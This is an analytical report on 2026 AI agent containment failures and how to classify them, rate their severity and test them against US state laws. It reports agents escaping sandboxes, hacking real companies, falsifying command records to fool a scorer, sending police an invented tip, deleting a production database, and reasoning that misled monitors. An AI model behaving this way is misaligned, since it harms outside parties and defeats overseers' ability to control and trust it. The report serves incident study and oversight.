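Irregular published its own post-mortem in August. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that the company attributed the incidents to "human oversight", evidently meaning a lapse. The company also argued that models need internet access for tests to measure their hacking abilities fully.

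The admission is credible, because a company that sells test environments has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. It is also consistent with the account from Anthropic, which said that both companies could have checked every route to the internet before testing, watched the logs during it, and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

Even if Irregular's explanation of the barrier is correct, it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. That question becomes more important if realistic tests need a live internet connection, because more tests will then have no network barrier by design, and operators will depend on the agent to respect written limits.

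In a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. A misconfigured network therefore cannot explain what the model did.

### Visa forms and a false homicide tip

The October 2026 cases also involved agents with live web access, but their tasks were unrelated to hacking. In the visa-form case, agents used the State Department's real website when their practice copies failed to load. They filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

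The agents could reach the real form without bypassing any controls, because it was on a public website and the practice copy did not block access to it. The classification therefore depends mostly on the operator's instructions. If the operator had told the agents to use only the practice copy, the filings were continued crossings. If the operator had simply told them to complete the form, the filings were closer to unwitting crossings, and the operator should have foreseen what an agent might do when the copy failed.

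Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that the agents were "acting on their own". That is true in the sense that nobody asked them to file real applications, but filling in a visa form was their assigned task, and they kept doing it in the wrong place. The operator also missed the problem after the first filing, which came three months before the rest.

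More is public about the instructions in a related case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

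The model should not be cleared, even though the only listed rule it may have broken is the one against destructive submissions. The agencies' definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and any operator would expect an agent not to send the police invented evidence. Much of the blame still belongs to the instructions, because telling an agent to make up activities on random live websites is likely to produce some bad ones.

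Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended action without naming the organisations involved. The company considers all four significantly less severe than its hacking incidents. In one category, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The latter deserves a separate classification because the agent defeated a working barrier, even if the consequences are small and the barrier belongs to the website rather than the operator.

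### Where the Hugging Face incident falls

The attack on Hugging Face gets the most serious answer to almost every question. The agents overcame a working barrier, broke an explicit rule about method, and acted without instructions from OpenAI or an adversary. They recognised that the attack was outside the task and went ahead anyway. Some of them also falsified command records to mislead the scorer, which is a form of concealment even if no human was the target.

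The event therefore involved a defeated barrier. OpenAI's incomplete repairs and missing monitors made the escape easier and let it last longer, but they did not make it a misconfiguration in the same sense as Anthropic's cases. In those cases, the route to the internet was open.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew the same contrast, noting that Anthropic's models had not used an unknown flaw to get online. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called Anthropic's incidents similar but "less impressive". Both comparisons are accurate, but they partly reflect a difference in opportunity. Anthropic's models faced no working barrier to the internet, so the July incidents cannot show whether they would have broken through one.

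Anthropic later simulated coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in about 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the Claude models on general release attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests did so in 38% of runs. These figures are rough at best, because an automated system built the scenarios and models could have correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

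### Infrastructure failure or a finding about the agents

People still disagree about what Anthropic's incidents show, and some see them as infrastructure failures. BTW Media argues that restarting such tests should depend on whether the network's controls keep an agent away from unauthorised systems, not on whether a model can tell that a system is real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", because the environment had accidentally given the model false information.

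The infrastructure view is right about what to fix first. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and there is no good reason to doubt it. Engineers also know how to check isolation, while nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will behave well.

It is less convincing as an account of what happened. The open connection was necessary for the incidents, but so was the models' conduct, because the incidents would not have happened if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real.

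Anthropic's replays show that neither the environment nor the model fully explains what happened. Models behaved differently in the same environment. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to take the next step in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. The environment also mattered, since a note from the operator reduced Opus 4.7's rate of action against the real company from about 69% to zero.

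The models are also hard to rank from bad to good, because a model that behaves well in one incident may behave badly in another. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

A narrower version of the infrastructure view, that the incidents revealed nothing new about the models, is defensible about the type of fault but wrong about its severity. Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness before, and says the incidents do not represent a new kind of misalignment. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. But it also says that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had previously reported, and that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment that serious.

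A developer has an interest in classifying an incident as a misconfiguration rather than a fault in the model. A misconfiguration is embarrassing, but the company can fix it quickly and share the blame with a contractor. A fault in the model casts doubt on a product the company sells and may affect its legal duties, since duties under some state laws depend on whether a model used deceptive techniques. Anthropic's July report listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all of which favored Anthropic. For that reason alone, readers should have given the report's label less weight.

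Anthropic deserves credit for commissioning the work that undermined its own label and publishing the result within six weeks. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The September report's message that newer models do better is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers should be equally careful with it. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in about a third.

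The September report also weakens the idea that an agent's conduct is separate from human error. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some exercises meant to teach the model to accept that a task was impossible. It worried about their quality, had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and found that its employees preferred the version without them. It now calls the removal a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises scored lower for biased reasoning, with a median of 2 on a ten-point scale, against 4 for the released model. If an investigator finds that an agent chose badly, the next question is what in its training made that choice likely, and the answer may well be another human decision.

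### Why awareness is hard to establish

A reporting rule that depended on an agent's knowledge or intent would be very difficult to apply, even though criminal law often depends on such factors and a knowing escape is more alarming than an accidental one.

An agent's written reasoning may be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Reasoning that does not mention a limit is therefore only weak evidence that the agent failed to recognise one.

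Asking the agent afterwards does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on how the investigator asks. When researchers paused replays of the Mythos 5 run and asked whether its actions might do real harm, it said they might 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it had authorisation to access the real company's system, but when asked who had granted it, the model said every time that it had none.

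Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for doubts it did not write down. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences on 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated. In 44 of them, the tool produced a signal that the environment was real. This suggests the model had unwritten doubts, but the tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

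An agent's belief that it is in a simulation causes a further problem. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulated environments. In tests, the assumption is usually correct. If this belief excused an agent's conduct, it would excuse almost anything the agent did during a test, even when the sandbox had failed and the harm was real. It would also reward biased reasoning, since a model that explained away every warning would look more innocent than one that took the warnings seriously.

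Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, it flagged about half.

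### What the actions alone can settle

Investigators can answer four of the five questions without knowing what the agent believed, using the environment's settings, the prompt, the material the agent read and the action log. The purpose of an altered record may still be uncertain.

Only the question of whether the agent recognised the limit depends on its reasoning. It is more practical for an investigator to ask what evidence of the limit had reached the agent before it acted, and whether a careful reader would have understood it. Courts apply a similar test for negligence when they ask what a reasonable person would have realised. Anthropic's comparison with fresh copies of the model is one way to answer this. Human reviewers could also read the outputs in the log and judge whether they made the limit clear.

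Written reasoning is still worth reading, because actions can also mislead. The monitor that missed Mythos 5 caught the research model's attack, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. The model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise. Investigators should let reasoning make a classification more serious but not less. They should normally take an agent's statement that it is breaking a rule as evidence that it recognized this, but they should check a claim that nothing is real against what the agent had seen.

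This approach would have given a better answer in July. Before anyone ran a replay, the log showed that Mythos 5 had tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address and then open an account on a public software registry. Anthropic said at the time that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. The log was enough to classify the run as a continued crossing, regardless of what the model had written about simulations.

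## Coding the event and rating its severity

Once an operator has worked out what happened and why, it has to record the event in a form that others can count and compare. Coding means answering the same questions about every event and picking each answer from a fixed list. A regulator can tell more easily from five hundred coded records than from five hundred written accounts whether agents are defeating more barriers than they did last year. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommended a standard, authoritative classification system for AI incidents.

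No existing scheme works well for coding containment failures and rating their severity. Security schemes are mostly designed for attacks by people, and AI schemes mostly sort events by the harm they caused.

### VERIS and the missing actor

The security field's best-known scheme is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon's annual study, used it to compare more than 31,000 security incidents reported by almost a hundred contributors. VERIS has four main axes:

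- The actor is whoever caused the event. Actors are external (outsiders), internal (employees, contractors and other staff) or partners (suppliers and others with a business relationship).
- The action is what the actor did. There are seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Misconfiguration is a kind of error.
- The asset is the thing the event affected, such as a server or a laptop.
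- The attribute is the property the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* illustrates the scheme with a missing laptop. If a thief took it from a car, the actor is external and the action is physical, while if an employee lost it, the actor is internal and the action is an error. The asset is the same in both cases, but a company would respond to each differently.

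An AI agent acting without instructions does not fit neatly into any of the VERIS actor categories. It is not an employee or a supplier. The external category covers outsiders, acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance, but not an organisation's own software acting by itself. "Internal" is probably the nearest fit, because insiders have trust and access, as agents do. But internal actors appeared in only 12% of the breaches that Hylender and colleagues studied, so coding many agent incidents as internal could make it look as if employees had become much more dangerous.

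Human error causes a different problem. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) does not count a person as an actor if their only role was a contributory mistake. For example, if an employee misconfigures an application and someone else then breaks into it, only the intruder goes in the record. This rule is sensible when the intruder is a criminal, but in Anthropic's July cases it would leave out the people who left the internet connection open and keep only an agent that VERIS cannot describe.

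If a coder ignored that rule and entered both the engineer's error and the agent's hacking, the record still would not show which of them did the hacking. VERIS codes show only that an actor and an action were part of the same incident, according to the VERIS overview. VERIS lets coders link each actor to its actions, but according to the overview, this takes much more work than most incident reports need.

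Other security catalogues have similar gaps. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a public tracker, codes each event by AI company, agent, technique and method of first entry. It takes the entry methods from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and records "N/A" where none matches. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because an agent that starts inside its operator's network does not need to break in.

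### The Hugging Face incident in VERIS

VERIS records an event from the victim's standpoint. When an incident has two victims, researchers split it into two linked entries, according to Verizon's *This Framework Ain't Big Enough for the Both of Us*. The July break-in therefore needs one entry for Hugging Face and another for OpenAI, whose own systems the agents also compromised. (The customer application that an agent took over at Modal would need a third.)

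| Axis | Hugging Face's entry | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | External | Internal, for lack of a better category |
| Motive | No good fit | No good fit |
| Action | Hacking, and arguably malware, since the agents ran code on its servers | Hacking, and misuse of the access the agents already had |
| Asset | Servers | Servers in a research cluster |
| Attribute | Confidentiality (private data and credentials) | Integrity (falsified command records and administrator access) |

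VERIS records a motive for each actor. *Actor Variables* includes the value "Not Applicable (unintentional action)", which fits OpenAI fairly well, since the company did not intend a break-in. The agents, however, broke in on purpose to learn how a test was scored, so the value does not fit them.

Hugging Face's entry shows that an outsider got into its servers and took private data, which is what its security team needs to know. But the same codes would fit an attack by a criminal gang, and none of them shows that the intruder was an AI agent whose operator had lost control of it.

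### Schemes built for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from AI hazards, in which harm was only a credible possibility. Its monitor applies these labels to news coverage. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event.

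The monitor has misapplied this simple distinction to at least one containment failure. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* covers the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes together. Its summary reports that agents hacked outside companies, yet the entry labels the event a hazard on the grounds that the coverage described no actual harm. The same entry lists economic and reputational harm. An AI system wrote both the summary and the explanation, and the coverage apparently focused on future dangers, which may have caused the error. This case shows why a person should check the labels, though one bad entry doesn't show how often the monitor gets them wrong.

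With that label corrected, the Hugging Face incident would look like this in the monitor:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Incident or hazard | Incident |
| AI principles at stake | Safety; robustness and digital security |
| Industry | Digital security |
| Affected stakeholders | Business |
| Type of harm | Economic or property; reputational |
| Business function | ICT management and information security |
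| Task of the AI system | Reasoning and planning |

These values would fit Anthropic's July incidents equally well, and the monitor's combined entry uses one set for both companies. They leave out the most important difference between the cases, which is that OpenAI's agents defeated a working barrier while Anthropic's models found an open connection.

Even a correct label can mislead, because the monitor classifies events by the harm they cause. It correctly lists a different case as an incident, in which a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). But if an agent escapes and does no damage, the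 event is at most a hazard, the same category used for news stories about what AI might do in the future. The US agencies' definition of a control incident avoids this problem because it does not require harm to an outside party.

CSET's follow-up paper lists the contents of an incident report: the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. A company could include an agent's instructions and limits under these headings, but it could also fill in all of them without mentioning either.

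The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 of its incidents, which the paper describes as harm events. By September 2026, the numbering on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1,697. The collection is broad enough to include incident 1,697, in which a police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. The database's editors decide what to admit under a growing set of rules, because nobody has settled what counts as AI.

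The database contains few failures from testing, since outsiders rarely see what happens in a developer's tests. MIT's *Incident Overview*, which analyses it, classes only 2% of the incidents as happening before deployment. But the Hugging Face break-in and all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents began in tests, so the database is a poor guide to how common such events are.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much narrower. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), an article from early October, reports that the database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Mawson does not give the rule for admitting an incident, so the count is hard to interpret. The same article mentions 53 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents uploaded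 users' images to outside platforms. Counting each case separately would raise the total from 30 to 83, while treating them as a single fault would raise it to 31.

### Four extra fields

Adding "AI agent" to the list of actors in VERIS would help, but it would mix agents that act by themselves with agents that people use as tools. The AI Incident Database already has this problem. Its page on AI agent systems includes an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group allegedly tricked Anthropic's Claude Code into doing most of the work. People chose the targets and gave the orders.

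Four fields, added to either scheme, would recover most of what it loses:

| What the codes lose | VERIS | OECD monitor | Extra field, and its value for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agent it was | Lost in Hugging Face's entry | In the written summary only | Operator: OpenAI |
| Whether anyone instructed the action, and what the agent did at the limit | Partly: "hacking" suggests that it got past a barrier | Lost | Class of containment failure: defeated barrier |
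| Human mistakes that contributed | Lost if someone else did the damage | Lost | Contributing errors: incomplete repairs, missing monitors |
| How close the event came to something worse | Lost | Lost | Barriers still holding: none |

The second field records one of the five classes from the ordered test of cause. An attack through hidden commands would be a "directed action", so the coder would enter the attacker as the actor. In the third field, the coder can record an operator's mistakes without presenting them as the whole explanation.

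At least one registry, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, already collects similar information. It records what an agent did, what caused it to do so, what it could access, whether a safeguard existed and worked, and whether anyone was harmed. Each entry must also cite a supporting source and quote from it. Enkrypt AI sells security products for AI, so it has some incentive to make agents look dangerous, but the choice of fields is sound.

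### Three ways to measure severity

NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but leave the scores to future work. They mention two relevant factors, the actions the agent took and the impact on internal or external systems. Operators may have to wait some time for the scores, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, does not list them among the institute's priorities for future work on incidents.

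Actual harm is the most familiar measure. MIT's *Incident View*, for example, scores incidents from the AI Incident Database in ten categories of harm. Victims and insurers need harm scores, and people can check them against evidence. But existing scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, as *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out. The bigger problem for containment failures is that harm depends partly on luck. In October, volunteers working with Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that several companies' models had tried to get past registration and bot checks on a US government website during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt had succeeded. Those attempts would score zero for harm, as would an agent that broke out of its sandbox and happened to do nothing destructive.

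Another approach is to ask how far people lost control. The RAND research institute's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

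Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in their "Loss of Control Playbook", offer something closer to a scale. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. The result is three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
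- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An event counts as a bounded loss of control rather than a deviation when its economic damage reaches the level at which the US government treats an event as national. The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly did far less damage than that, so it counts as a deviation, as does the PocketOS deletion.

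*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses an even stricter definition, covering only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which include many agents coordinating in ways nobody planned. The Hugging Face event had features of both, because the agents coordinated without OpenAI's knowledge and knowingly broke their limits. But OpenAI regained control by ordinary means, so the event does not meet this definition.

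These scales are useful for planning, and Stix and colleagues also hope theirs will prevent false alarms about loss of control. They are much less useful for comparing the events of 2026, because nearly all of those events would fall in the lowest category or outside the scale.

The remaining approach is to count the barriers that still stood between the event and a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this in its International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. INES rates an event on harm to people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside a plant, and "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that remained. The event gets the highest of the three ratings. Defence in depth alone can raise an event to level 3 at most, even if no radiation is released. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety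 systems but released no radiation, and it was rated level 3.

This suits AI agents because it gives weight to events that could easily have gone worse. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) similarly includes controllability, or containment, among the criteria in its incident framework. The weakness of counting barriers is that somebody has to decide what qualifies as one. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities. If so, operators will tend to count monitors that would not have worked.

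### Three events on two scales

A simple harm scale is enough to show how the two approaches differ:

- 0: no reported damage.
- 1: damage that the victim can undo within a day.
- 2: exposed private data, lost data or an outage of more than a day, at one or a few organisations.
- 3: the same at many organisations.
- 4: death or serious injury.

To rate an agent incident on the barrier scale, the coder can use the method that the INES manual applies to many facilities other than working power reactors. The coder counts the remaining barriers and adjusts the rating for the worst that could have happened. Four barriers are relevant to most agents: a limit on what the agent can reach, an automatic stop, staff who learn of the activity in time to end it, and protection at the affected system, such as its own security or a backup. A barrier counts only if it worked during the event or a test has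 shown that it would have.

The agent's own restraint should not count. Anthropic's replays showed that a model that backs off once may rarely do so again.

| Barriers still holding | Many organisations at risk | A few at risk | One at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers come from the INES manual, whose columns refer to the level of the worst accident a facility could have. The columns here use the number of organisations at risk as a rough substitute.

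In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got past the sandbox, no automatic stop ended the attack, and OpenAI's staff found out too late to end it. Hugging Face's security detected the agents but did not keep them out. A generous coder might count the detection as one barrier, but the rating is 3 either way because many organisations were at risk.

In the harmless event, on September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The sandbox and the automatic stop both failed. The chatbot was open to questions, so its security was not tested. The only barrier that held was the staff, who saw the alert and ended the run by hand. The rating is 3 because only one barrier held and an agent loose on the internet could in principle reach many organisations.

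Every barrier failed at PocketOS. The agent could reach the production database, nothing stopped it automatically, nobody could have intervened in nine seconds, and the backups were lost too. But the event is rated 1 because the danger was confined to one company's service.

| Event | Harm | Barriers holding | Barrier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 2 (private data exposed) | 0 of 4 | 3 |
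| OpenAI agent online, September 20 | 0 (no reported damage) | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| PocketOS deletion | 2 (lost data, 30-hour outage) | 0 of 4 | 1 |

The Hugging Face incident rates the same as PocketOS on the harm scale, and the same as the September 20 event, which hurt nobody, on the barrier scale. INES keeps only the higher rating, but reports of these incidents should keep both because both comparisons are informative. PocketOS's customers need to know about the lost bookings, while a regulator or another developer with a similar sandbox can learn more from September 20. The ratings don't settle whether the law should require a report of an event that hurt nobody.

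OpenAI could reasonably object that a 3 is too harsh for September 20, since its monitoring worked and the agent only asked a chatbot some questions. If that agent could not have attacked anyone, "a few at risk" would be the better column and the rating would fall to 2. An outsider can't settle this without knowing more about the model.

Counting barriers also assumes that they fail independently. Once OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, any monitor or automatic stop running on it was only as secure as the cluster. A coder should count barriers as one if a single failure could remove them all.

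### Would two coders agree?

A coding scheme is usable if two people who read the same evidence separately give the same answers. Otherwise, an increase in the number of defeated barriers recorded might only mean that a stricter coder has joined the team. A single coder can also change its mind, as Anthropic did about its July incidents, though it had new evidence by then.

None of the AI schemes described here seems to publish a figure for agreement between its coders. The AI Incident Database holds a set of codes named *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, apparently one person's application of CSET's taxonomy of harms. Anyone with a second annotator's codes for the same incidents could calculate the agreement for that taxonomy.

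The calculation needs care, because coders agree often by chance when a category is rare. Suppose two people code 100 incidents, and each marks two as happening before deployment, in line with MIT's 2%. They agree on one of these and disagree about the other, so three incidents carry a mark from somebody. They have given the same answer for 98 of the 100 incidents, which sounds excellent. But two people assigning the label at random at that rate would agree about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.961). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

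kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.49 is mediocre. Because containment failures are rare in tests, percentage agreement can be high even when kappa is mediocre.

Using an AI model as the coder doesn't solve the problem. MIT uses a language model for its classifications, which can apply the same instructions to every report far more cheaply than people can. But a model that misclassifies one kind of event may do so every time.

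Coders should find it easier to agree on some of the proposed fields than on others. The operator's name and whether an automatic stop worked are matters of fact, but the number of organisations at risk is a judgement, and two coders would probably differ most on it, as the September 20 case shows. Worked examples like VERIS's laptop, with the reasons for each choice written beside it, would help. Before adopting a scheme, an authority could also have two people separately code the 30 incidents in the Vienna database, and then rewrite or drop any field on which the two often disagreed.

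## Testing the event against US state frontier AI laws

A severity rating can help a regulator judge how worrying an event was, but it doesn't determine whether anyone has to report the event. In the United States, that depends mostly on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. No federal law clearly requires companies to report containment failures, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way. The definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside it.

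### Who has to report, and to whom

SB 53 places the reporting duty on developers, not operators. Its enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones, whose revenue (with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small company that trained a frontier model would therefore have to report but would not be fined for failing to do so.

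The computing threshold is based on the computing power used in training, so a model can qualify even if it is never released. This matters for the Hugging Face incident because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

California acted first, and New York and Illinois largely copied it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) treats this convergence as more important than the small remaining differences. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a core template that all three states share.

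| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment signed March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
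| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The signing dates come from three law-firm summaries: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the amendment's text (New York State Assembly, 2026). This probably excludes few of the big developers.

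Only California's law was in force in July 2026, so OpenAI would have owed no report to New York or Illinois even if the break-in had plainly been a critical safety incident. After a similar event in 2027, a developer would have to consider whether each of the three states' laws required a report.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident through the same state channels, so Hugging Face could have done so. But the agencies are only required to review reports from developers.

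States have difficulty discovering incidents that developers keep quiet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois, unlike the other two states, will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these auditors check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might find an unreported incident but would not necessarily look for one.

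### Four categories of critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of these descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
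4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless someone was hurt.

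The second category depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which requires both a scale of harm and a type of conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

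The Hugging Face incident met the conduct part in two ways, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. But the damage was far below the required scale and nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could still apply.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers also contains a slightly wider definition, which covers models below the computing threshold and counts theft of model weights even if it causes only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees have special protection, but it does not change what a company must report.

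### The Hugging Face incident under the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena divide the fourth category into three elements (deception, the exception for evaluations, and increased risk) and find each uncertain. They wrote in July, before OpenAI's fuller account and METR's investigation, which provide better evidence on some of the points they left open.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that some agents had falsified command records to fool OpenAI's automated scorer. That probably counts as deceiving the developer, just as an employee who submits a false timesheet deceives the employer even if only a computer reads it.

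But the deception also has to be a means of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. There is good evidence that the agents both deceived and subverted, but mostly in separate acts, a difficulty that Arnold and Llerena do not discuss. The agents left the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which defeated a control without obviously deceiving anybody. They aimed the false records at a scorer, which measures results and may not be a control or a monitor. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, which would have made it a kind of monitor.

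The exception for evaluations is easier to assess. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the exception arguably inapplicable, which seems right. The exception is sensible because developers run many tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without it every such deception could become a legal question. But it may go too far if an agent actually escaped during a test of whether it would trick its way out, because the developer could argue that the escape took place within an evaluation designed to elicit it.

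Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking, like most improvements in a model's capabilities, raises the possible consequences of what the model does. The incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

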